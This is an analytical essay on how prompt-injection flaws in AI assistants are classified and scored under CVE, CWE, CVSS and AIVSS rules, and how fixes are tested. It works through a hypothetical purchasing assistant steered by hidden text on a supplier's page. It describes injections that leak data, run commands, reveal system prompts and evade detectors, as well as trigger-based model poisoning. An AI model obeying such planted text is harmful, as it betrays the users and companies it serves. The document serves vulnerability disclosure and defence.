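CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each CVE record numbers and describes one publicly disclosed flaw and identifies the affected products. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Researchers, vendors and customers can use the number to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw.

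CVE numbering authorities assign the numbers. Many are vendors that cover their own products, and others are research groups, bounty companies or national response teams. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authority whose remit fits best, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, another authority assigns the number.

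*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains why a CVE number matters. The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have one. When US rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. Commercial scanners also usually identify the software on a machine and look up its CVE numbers. Many security teams will therefore never deal with a flaw that has no number.

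A CVE record for the purchasing assistant would state that certain versions let a supplier's page trigger an email containing confidential prices. A CWE entry, from MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, instead names a type of weakness, such as mixing instructions and untrusted text in one prompt.

### Harm or a broken policy

Version 4.2.0 of the rules, in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two clauses. The harm clause covers weaknesses that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The policy clause covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

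The harm clause is a version of the harm criterion. It covers the leaked price list, but it covers the assistant's preference for B only if that preference counts as a loss of integrity. The policy clause, which matches CERT/CC's definition, doesn't mention harm. Suppose the assistant's developer states in its documentation that text on a supplier's page cannot give the assistant instructions. Hidden text that makes the assistant prefer B would violate that policy even if the company loses nothing, so the policy clause could cover attacker influence alone.

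The semicolon leaves it unclear whether a flaw has to satisfy both clauses. A later rule suggests that it doesn't. That rule says conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, but it lists "another violation of security policy" as an example of a security impact, so breaking a policy is an impact in itself. The version in force in 2020, which Spring and colleagues quote, was more explicit. Under that version, an authority *should* accept an issue that violates a product's security policy, and *may* accept one that has a negative impact.

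The policy clause gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer who promises that an assistant ignores instructions in web pages creates a policy that an attacker can violate, and could avoid this by promising nothing. Similarly, the rules don't normally count physical attacks, but they do if the product claims to resist them, for example by deleting its data after several failed logins. Implicit policies weaken the incentive, because an authority can decide that users reasonably expect a protection nobody wrote down. But that decision is left to the authority's judgement, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same flaw.

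Several other rules make it easier for an AI flaw to get a number. An authority must not base its decision solely on whether a product uses AI. It should assign a number whether or not a fix exists, so the difficulty of fixing prompt injection is not a reason to refuse one. If it can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can refer to the issue.

However, getting past a detector doesn't usually qualify for a CVE number. The rules, which don't mention prompt injection, exclude ways around "inherently imperfect detection" unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Slipping an email past an injection classifier would not normally qualify on its own, but it could if the email then made the assistant leak files. A researcher could still argue that a detector is fundamentally ineffective and that the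 exception applies, since Nasr and colleagues got past most of the detectors they tested over 90% of the time.

The rules also let an authority treat "residual insecurity left by an incomplete Fix" as a new vulnerability. Restricting the purchasing assistant's email tool to addresses inside the company stops the leak, but B's page still biases the choice of supplier. If that bias violates a policy, the authority could mark the leak as fixed and open a second record for the bias. Customers would learn more from those two records than from one record marked "fixed".

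### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

An authority that accepts a flaw also has to name the product that contains it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that this should almost always be the application, or the framework that loads and runs the model. NVIDIA proposes two test questions:

1. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
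2. Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and repair it?

NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. A model that gives a bad answer to a malicious input is still computing an output from its parameters, as designed. NVIDIA compares it to a database that answers a malicious query, where the flaw is in the application that let the query through. Since attackers can mislead any model they have unrestricted access to, a CVE number for one model would only record a weakness that all models share.

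The exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, for example so that it mislabels any image containing a hidden trigger. The damage is in a particular file that users can identify and replace. Even then, NVIDIA often prefers other remedies, such as checking where the training data came from. The CVE rules similarly allow, but don't require, a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious.

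NVIDIA's argument works well for the emailed price list. The same model could not email the list in a product without an email tool, and the assistant's developer can fix the leak by restricting that tool. The argument works less well for the tilt, which arises when the model compares the suppliers.

The answer to the first test question also depends on what a model is for. If its function is to output whatever its parameters produce, even a poisoned model cannot fail. But if its function includes prioritizing the developer's instructions over a web page's, as OpenAI trains its models to do, a successful prompt injection is a failure.

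The case for CVEs for models is weaker on the second question. Known attacks succeed far more often against some models than against others, and customers can act on that difference. But it is a difference of degree, and a CVE record can only list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, so customers would learn more from a benchmark score.

NVIDIA's account of CVE policy is also narrower than the policy itself. It includes the harm clause but omits the policy clause, and it describes CVEs as a way to track fixable weaknesses, although the rules don't require a fix to exist.

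Under another rule, the choice of criterion can affect which product gets the CVE number. The rule applies when many products share a flaw because they all use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use it, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. Developers can prevent an assistant from emailing outsiders, so under the harm criterion each leaking assistant would get its own number, as NVIDIA recommends. But nobody knows how to let a model weigh untrusted text without some risk of illegitimate influence, so under the influence criterion the rule could lead to one number for the whole technology.

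### A CVE for machine learning itself

Spring and colleagues, who worked at the institute that houses CERT/CC, explored what such a broad number would do. They used the example of a flaw described in a CERT/CC notice. Attackers can make classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, give wrong answers that the attackers choose. The researchers applied each of the 2020 rules and concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve a CVE number. Because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, one number would cover every product that used it. CVE-2004-2761 was a precedent. It covers a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files.

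To show that the flaw violated a policy, Spring and colleagues suggested treating a classifier's acceptable error rate as its security policy. An attacker can push the error rate above that limit by feeding the classifier inputs that would otherwise be rare. The purchasing company could write a similar policy that no hidden text may shift the choice of supplier by more than 1 percentage point. The text on B's page shifts it by 15 points, so it would violate the policy even if nothing leaked. They warn that security analysts may find such probabilistic policies hard to reason about.

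They hoped that CVE numbers would get machine learning researchers and security teams talking to each other. Owners might also discover that more of their systems were vulnerable than they had realised, and add protections or stop using some of them.

But they found serious practical problems. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for fixing it. Companies rarely reveal which algorithms their products use, so scanners would struggle to find affected products. The flaw also scored 10.0, the maximum, on the standard severity scale, because the reasonable worst case included a crashed car. The researchers doubted this score was sensible. Several of them and their CERT/CC colleagues thought a category such as a CWE entry would suit the flaw better than a CVE number.

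That seems right for a fact about a whole technology, but a trained model usually has an owner and a name. Spring and colleagues considered a trained model "fairly clearly a product" that could have a CVE number. Their work supports NVIDIA's objection to assigning CVE numbers to general properties of machine learning, but not its broader view that models shouldn't receive them.

### The working group's unfinished guidance

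The CVE Program has tried to settle these questions. According to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a working group on AI formed in August 2024. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which approves the programme's rules, show that the group was drafting a position on AI flaws in early January 2025. Two weeks later, the Board heard that the group had surveyed its members on which specific cases should get a number, with "surprisingly mixed results".

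By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit.

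The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final playbook, and the August 2026 rules mention AI only in the ban on deciding by type of technology. AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software have given the programme a more urgent problem. More than 700 people registered for a forum the CVE Program (2026) held on the subject in July, and some participants said vulnerability reports had increased at least tenfold. Authorities under that pressure may have little time for borderline cases such as a tilted recommendation.

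The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies that find flaws in large numbers, leans towards the harm criterion. It tells these companies not to assign a CVE number if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in a setup that is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. This instruction applies to any flaw they find, so it isn't a policy on prompt injection specifically.

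### What the records describe

The CWE entry closest to prompt injection is CWE-1427. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the entry along with the CVE records that cite it. Software has this weakness when it builds prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish users' input from the developer's directives. This definition describes how an attacker gains influence and doesn't require any particular harm.

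In mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records cited CWE-1427, up from 19 a month earlier on GCVE's CWE-1427 page. The table sorts 18 of the 29 by the consequence each record describes. A record with several consequences appears in the first row that fits.

| Consequence described | Records |
|---|---|
| Running commands or code, or changing files | 10 |
| Exposing files or credentials | 2 |
| Changing comments or labels on a project's bug reports | 1 |
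| Spoofing, injected page content, or making a program load the wrong file | 3 |
| Revealing the system prompt | 1 |
| None | 1 |

Sixteen of the 18 descriptions therefore name a consequence beyond steering the model or revealing its instructions, though a few are vague. An older record that GCVE lists, CVE-2024-3303, also names one, since it describes an injection that could steal the contents of a private issue on the software platform GitLab.

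Only one record, CVE-2026-123653, has a description that includes no consequence. The record concerns a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix, and the description covers only an attacker's ability to manipulate the text used to prompt a model. But the record also has a severity rating with a low impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a link to a report about running commands. The description is probably incomplete, and the authority probably did not mean to issue a number for influence alone.

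CVE-2026-44246 is the record that comes closest to a vulnerability defined by attacker influence alone. It concerns an agent that sorted bug reports for the medical imaging software nnU-Net. Anyone with a GitHub account could open a report and steer the agent beyond its intended purpose. The agent could only comment on that report and change its labels, so the damage was small, but it acted with the project's authority.

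The standard severity scale also encourages authorities to name a harm. It rates a flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a flaw that affects none of them scores zero. To score the tilt towards B above zero, an authority would have to call it a loss of integrity.

Most of these records support NVIDIA's view of where the flaw is. For example, according to CVE-2026-109440, web content could make the agent LangAlpha run code because its tools had no list of permitted commands and didn't require human approval. CVE-2026-115415 describes a prompt that could turn off the masking of secrets in one of Amazon's agent tools. In both cases, a developer could block the harm without making the model harder to steer.

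The 18 records are not a random sample, and the number of records under CWE-1427 is a poor guide to how many injection flaws have CVE numbers. According to MITRE's guidance, indirect injection may belong under a different weakness, yet five of the 18 descriptions use that term. Another record concerns a calculator program that ran mathematical expressions as code, which is a conventional programming error.

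### A number for a revealed system prompt

CVE-2026-126767 covers a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from the company OpsTree, that let users get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. The security company VulnCheck assigned the number in November 2026, with a severity of medium. Some vendors would not classify this flaw as a vulnerability. Microsoft, for example, states in its severity table that extracting a system prompt is not one.

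VulnCheck can defend its decision under either clause of the CVE definition. The prompt was meant to be hidden, so revealing it breaks an implicit policy and causes a small loss of confidentiality. The description adds that the revealed instructions help attackers write further injections, so it treats an increase in attackers' future influence as part of what makes the flaw serious.

Microsoft can reply that developers shouldn't rely on a system prompt staying secret, so revealing one breaks no policy. Both positions are reasonable, and the CVE rules allow either. The same finding may therefore receive a CVE number in OpsTree's product but not in Copilot, where Microsoft would normally decide first. Someone comparing the two products by their CVE counts could wrongly conclude that only OpsTree's assistant reveals its system prompt.

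### How much of the CVE list concerns AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a team of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 of them (1.57%) were relevant to AI. Most of these (1.05% of all records) were traditional flaws in the software used to build or run AI systems. The remaining 670 or so (0.52%) concerned adversarial attacks on AI. Maugeri found that records of such attacks had become more common since 2024.

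If the agents wrongly put just 0.5% of the other records in the adversarial category, those mistakes would account for almost all of the 0.52%. The study also can't show how common such flaws are, because a low share could mean that attacks are rare, that few researchers report them, or that authorities reject the reports. Maugeri calls for more detailed records and more research on the types of attack that rarely appear.

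### Affected and fixed versions of a hosted model

A CVE record must identify at least one affected product and should say which versions are fixed. This is simple for installed software. For example, GitLab's record for one injection flaw lists versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2 as upgrades. But a hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers may not know when it changes. The CVE rules allow dates in place of version numbers and require a special tag if all the affected products exist only as hosted services.

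Dates work well when the developer prevents a harm with ordinary software. If the purchasing assistant were a hosted service and on 3 June its developer blocked the email tool from sending to outsiders, the CVE record could list the assistant as affected until that date.

They work less well when the developer retrains the model. Suppose retraining cuts the leak rate from 30 in 100 runs to 1 in 1,000. The assistant still counts as affected under the purchasing company's standard of 1 in 10,000, but another company might call it fixed. The CVE rules set no threshold. Under a strict influence criterion, the record might never list a fixed version.

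Many products combine installed software with a hosted model. The software's version number stays the same when the model behind it changes, so a version that was safe in May could be vulnerable in June. In CWE-1427, MITRE advises running each test several times and testing again whenever the model changes. A useful record would therefore identify the model and the test date as well as the software version.

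An unchanged model can become vulnerable again if attackers improve, as Claude Opus 5 did against the stronger version of Shade. Similarly, the CVE rules allow for a once-secure cryptographic algorithm to become a new vulnerability when computers get faster. An authority could use the same rule to reconsider whether a model that passed earlier tests is vulnerable.

Customers can use a record of when a hosted model was vulnerable, even though they can't patch the model themselves. The purchasing company could check which emails its assistant sent during that period and warn suppliers whose prices had leaked. If the record also covered the tilt, the company would know which orders to review.

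## Definitions that combine influence and harm, and how each would test a fix

Restricting the purchasing assistant's email tool stops the leak, but hidden text still biases orders towards B. Under the influence criterion, stopping the leak doesn't count as an improvement, while under the harm criterion, customers may not be warned about the remaining bias. Four definitions combine the two criteria, and each requires different evidence before a developer can close a report.

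### Unauthorised influence over a protected decision

A company could list the decisions that outsiders must not sway, and define a vulnerability as an attacker's ability to sway any of them. The purchasing company's list might include who receives the assistant's emails, which supplier gets an order and how much the company pays, but not how summaries are worded. This definition accounts for harm because the company chooses which decisions to list based on what could hurt it.

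No AI standard appears to use this definition, but it extends robust declassification, the rule that attackers must not learn more by interfering. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) explains that a program may disclose some secrets under this rule, as long as attackers don't influence whether or what it discloses. The broader definition applies the same condition to orders and payments.

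Askarov and Myers state the rule as a comparison in which all attacks that lead to a release of information should lead to the same release. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) also forbids attackers from influencing when a release happens. Timing matters for purchases too, since a page could change who wins an order by delaying it until A's discount runs out.

To close a report about the choice of supplier, the developer would run the assistant many times with the attacker's page and many times with a clean page that states the same price and delivery time. If the assistant chooses B equally often in both sets, the text on the attacker's page no longer has any illegitimate influence. For a decision that ordinary software controls, such as who can receive email, the developer can check the code instead.

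The main objection is that somebody has to write the list, and the developer, who has to repair whatever is on it, has a reason to keep it short. The purchasing company would want a longer list, and supplier A, which loses orders to the hidden text, has no say. A developer who writes the list alone can close the report about the tilt by leaving out the choice of supplier. It would help if developers published their lists before customers bought the product and let customers add decisions. The purchasing company could then see that the developer had not promised to protect its choice of supplier.

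### Influence as the vulnerability, harm as its severity

Another option is to count any illegitimate influence as a vulnerability and use harm to decide how serious it is. Restricting the email tool would then lower the vulnerability's severity without fixing it.

Microsoft's severity table looks similar, but it gives no rating to influence without a security impact, so harm still decides which reports count.

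The standard severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and higher scores are critical. The tilt scores above 0 only if it counts as a loss of integrity. According to Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring program, the standard rates the integrity impact on connected systems as low when the attacker can modify data but can't control the consequence, or can modify only a limited amount. An order that went to B because of hidden text arguably fits this description.

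The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page states that the database doesn't score flaws with no impact, and that no CVE record should describe one. The CVE rules are broader, because they also cover violations of a security policy. When details are missing, the database's staff assume the worst, and they give a flaw published with no details 10.0, the highest possible score. They might therefore give a record that said only "attackers can influence this assistant" either 10.0 or no score, depending on how they read it.

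*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) explains that an attack on an AI system can make its decisions worse without directly affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that CVSS captures such effects poorly.

OWASP's AI scoring project, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

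uplift = (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*

score = (*C* + uplift) × *M*

- *C* is the CVSS score.
- *F* is the sum of ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.
- *T* is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 1 if attackers are already using it.
- *M* is 1 if the developer has done little to limit the risk, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

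One of OWASP's examples resembles the tilt. An attacker gradually manipulates an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers, and no monitor detects it. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the agent's features add up to 6.5, which raises the final score to 7.1 and the severity rating from low to high.

Suppose the tilt has a CVSS score of 5.3, which OWASP gives to a logging fault whose only impact is a small loss of integrity. If the purchasing assistant's features add up to *F* = 5 and a demonstration exists, the tilt scores 7.6. When the uplift is large, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of focusing on the original flaw. But requiring an employee to approve every order would lower *F* only from 5 to 4 and the score from 7.6 to 7.1, even though a careful employee might catch most of the bad orders.

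The formula also handles the email repair badly, because the same repaired assistant can get a medium or a high score depending on how the assessor fills in the form. Suppose the leak had a CVSS score of 8.0, which makes its full score 9.0. If the assessor treats the email restriction as strong protection, the score falls to 6.0, which is medium. If the assessor decides the leak is gone and scores the remaining tilt separately, the result is 7.6, which is high.

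The difference arises because *M* never falls below 0.67. OWASP set this minimum because it says no protection can eliminate the risk that an agent's own features add. That is sensible for a classifier that catches most injections, but not for an email tool that can't send to outsiders. OWASP calls the minimum provisional and invites comments.

A developer who uses this definition can lower the severity by showing that a harmful event no longer happens. To close the report, the developer would need evidence that no illegitimate influence remains, which few could supply. People would still argue about harm when deciding whether the tilt deserves a severity score of 0 or 5.3.

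### One open weakness and many vulnerabilities

The developer could instead keep one record that supplier pages can steer the assistant, and leave it open as long as that was true. Separate records would each cover one harmful path, such as emailing the price list to an outsider, and the developer would close each one after blocking that path.

Fazelnia and colleagues propose most of the parts. They want a catalogue of AI weakness types, similar to CWE, and a separate database of individual vulnerabilities, each with a status such as "unresolved" or "patched". Their sample weakness, inadequate input filtering, affects the integrity of a model's output without changing the model, so it could cover the tilt. However, their weakness entries describe types of error across many products and have no status field, so marking a weakness as open in one product goes beyond their proposal.

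The developer would close the record about the leak by checking that the forbidden event no longer occurs. Closing the weakness would require paired runs against an attacker who keeps adapting the text, and the developer might never succeed.

A permanently open entry becomes useful if it includes a measurement, for example that hidden text raised B's share of orders from 40% to 55% in June tests on a named model. Without one, critics can fairly object that the same entry would fit every product that reads outside text. A customer could compare the figure with a competitor's, and a developer who halved the increase could show the improvement. Somebody would have to repeat the measurement whenever the model changed. Fazelnia and colleagues want similar reassessments for severity scores, but acknowledge that deciding how often to do them is hard and that constant monitoring is expensive.

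The developer may also close one path after another and never work on the weakness. If customers judge a product by its number of open vulnerabilities, the developer has little reason to do otherwise.

### Flaws reported outside the security system

Cattell and colleagues would leave the word "vulnerability" to security teams and add a broader category, the flaw, which they define as any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The model card, a document in which the developer describes what a model is for, would set that scope. A flaw needs no attacker and no security damage, so the category covers biased answers as well as the tilt. Their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, would have reporters and developers follow a process like the one for software vulnerabilities. An adjudicator would decide which reports were valid, and a public catalogue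 would list the flaws.

Cattell and colleagues also want reports to meet a statistical standard. Some events are unacceptable even once, while others count as a flaw only as part of a pattern. For the purchasing assistant, a single email containing the price list would count as a flaw. One order from B would not, but 110 orders from B out of 200 might.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting tool built on a similar idea. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. In its survey of 12 existing reporting systems, forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The tool requires six answers and produces one report that the user can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases.

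FLARE-AI covers security problems. One of its opening questions is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. For the tilt the answer is yes, which would lead to further questions about malicious use. Putting the tilt in a separate, non-security register is therefore one way to apply the idea of a flaw, but FLARE-AI doesn't require it.

The main objection to a separate register is that nobody may act on its reports. Security teams have deadlines, scanners and CVE numbers, while a flaw report might just sit in an inbox. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI in July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It does address a real problem, since they estimate that a researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations separately.

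The developer also has much control over what counts. If it writes only that the assistant "helps with purchasing" in the model card, almost any choice of supplier is within scope. Cattell and colleagues warn that a company might reject a valid report by saying that its system is operating within normal limits, a claim outsiders can't check. They also warn that a report of bias may rest on a biased sample. To close a report fairly, the developer would need to show an adjudicator the results of paired runs on a representative set of purchases. Longpre and colleagues accept that deciding what is reportable involves value judgements that others may dispute.

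### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a developer tests the repaired assistant *n* times and sees no leak. If each run leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leak is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Runs with no leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks in 100,000 exposures at that rate |
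|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

The bound is the highest leak rate consistent with the test results, and the actual rate may well be zero. But after 300 clean runs, a developer who calls the flaw fixed still can't rule out 1,000 thefts if the assistant goes on to read 100,000 hostile pages.

tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post about designing such programmes, suggests that researchers report a success rate over at least 20 attempts. That is plenty for showing that an attack works, since one success is enough. It is far too few for showing that an attack has stopped working.

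The purchasing company accepts a leak rate of up to 1 in 10,000. To support that limit, it would need about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs in total if one of them leaked. The restricted email tool doesn't need this sampling because the company can inspect its code.

Showing that the influence is gone requires a different calculation, because the assistant will sometimes choose B even without it. Many testers would look for a statistically significant difference between the two pages and close the report if they found none. With 30 runs on each page, that test would miss the original 15-point tilt almost 80% of the time.

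A better method is an equivalence test, in which the developer has to show that any remaining tilt is smaller than a limit set in advance. Suppose the hidden text has no effect and B normally wins 40% of orders. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer needs about 1,200 runs with each page if the limit is 5 percentage points, and about 30,000 if it is 1 point. The developer therefore has to decide how small a tilt is worth ruling out, given the number of runs required.

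Two common shortcuts make these tests look stronger than they are. A tester might run 10 wordings of an attack 30 times each and call the result 300 trials. Those trials give good evidence about the 10 wordings but little about others. If all 10 fail every time, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar wordings that work is still 26%. A developer might also make a small change after each failed test and test again. If an attack works 1% of the time and the changes do nothing, a 300-run test has only a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks, but there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten such tests will find none.

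### When the attacker chooses the text

All these bounds assume that the test texts are a random sample of what the assistant will later read. An attacker breaks that assumption by searching for a text that works and then using it repeatedly.

Suppose 1 wording in 10,000 makes the assistant leak every time and the rest never work. A tester who tries 300 random wordings has only a 3% chance of finding one that works, and will usually report an upper bound of 1% on the leak rate. That bound implies at most 1,000 leaks in 100,000 exposures, but an attacker who finds a working wording can cause a leak in all 100,000.

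An adaptive test with a fixed budget handles this more accurately. The developer tells the testers how the defence works and gives each of them, say, 40 hours and 5,000 attempts. Because each attempt builds on the last, a tester who fails 5,000 times counts as one independent trial. If ten testers all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar testers who would succeed is again 26%. If thirty all fail, it falls to about 10%.

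These numbers are much less comforting than "no successes in 50,000 attempts", but they describe the risk better. They apply only to attackers with similar skills and resources. A developer should therefore state the budget when it closes a report and test again when better attackers appear, as happened with Claude Opus 5.

A budget gives the developer a realistic way to close reports about influence. For example, the developer could report that no tester shifted the choice of supplier by more than 5 points in 40 hours. Someone can check that claim, and it doesn't require influence to be zero.

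### Verdicts on the purchasing assistant

The table shows how the four definitions apply after the developer has restricted the email tool. The assumptions are that the company protects the choice of supplier, that the developer's documentation says the assistant compares suppliers on price and delivery time, and that the price list cannot leak by any other route.

| Definition | Status | Severity of what remains | What customers learn |
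|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised influence over a protected decision | Leak closed, tilt open | No score, unless the company ranks its protected decisions | Supplier pages can't make the assistant email outsiders but can sway its choice of supplier |
| Influence as the vulnerability, harm as its severity | One vulnerability, still open | 0 or about 5.3 on CVSS, or 7.6 on AIVSS | The vulnerability remains, with a new severity score |
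| One open weakness and many vulnerabilities | Leak closed, weakness open | No score for the weakness | The leak is fixed, but supplier pages can still steer the assistant |
| Flaws reported outside the security system | Security report closed, flaw report open | A description of the harm, with no standard score | The leak is fixed, and the tilt appears in a separate register if anyone publishes it |

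Some of these verdicts change easily. If the company hadn't protected the choice of supplier, the whole case would be closed under the first definition. Under the third, the company could open a new vulnerability case for the money it loses through the tilt, but only after setting a stricter price rule, because B's orders comply with the 5% limit. Under the fourth, the tilt could count as normal behaviour if the documentation were vaguer.

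The severity definition gives customers the least clear message. Someone who sees a score fall from 9.0 to 7.6 can't tell that one danger has disappeared and another hasn't changed. The score needs a sentence beside it stating which danger is gone and which remains.

tianpan.co recommends that developers disclose the success rate that remains after a repair instead of implying that it is zero. A notice about the purchasing assistant could say that hidden text moved 15 orders in 100 in the latest tests, and name the model and the date. With about 200 orders to place, the manager could then decide whether 30 diverted orders would cost more than having someone compare the offers by hand.
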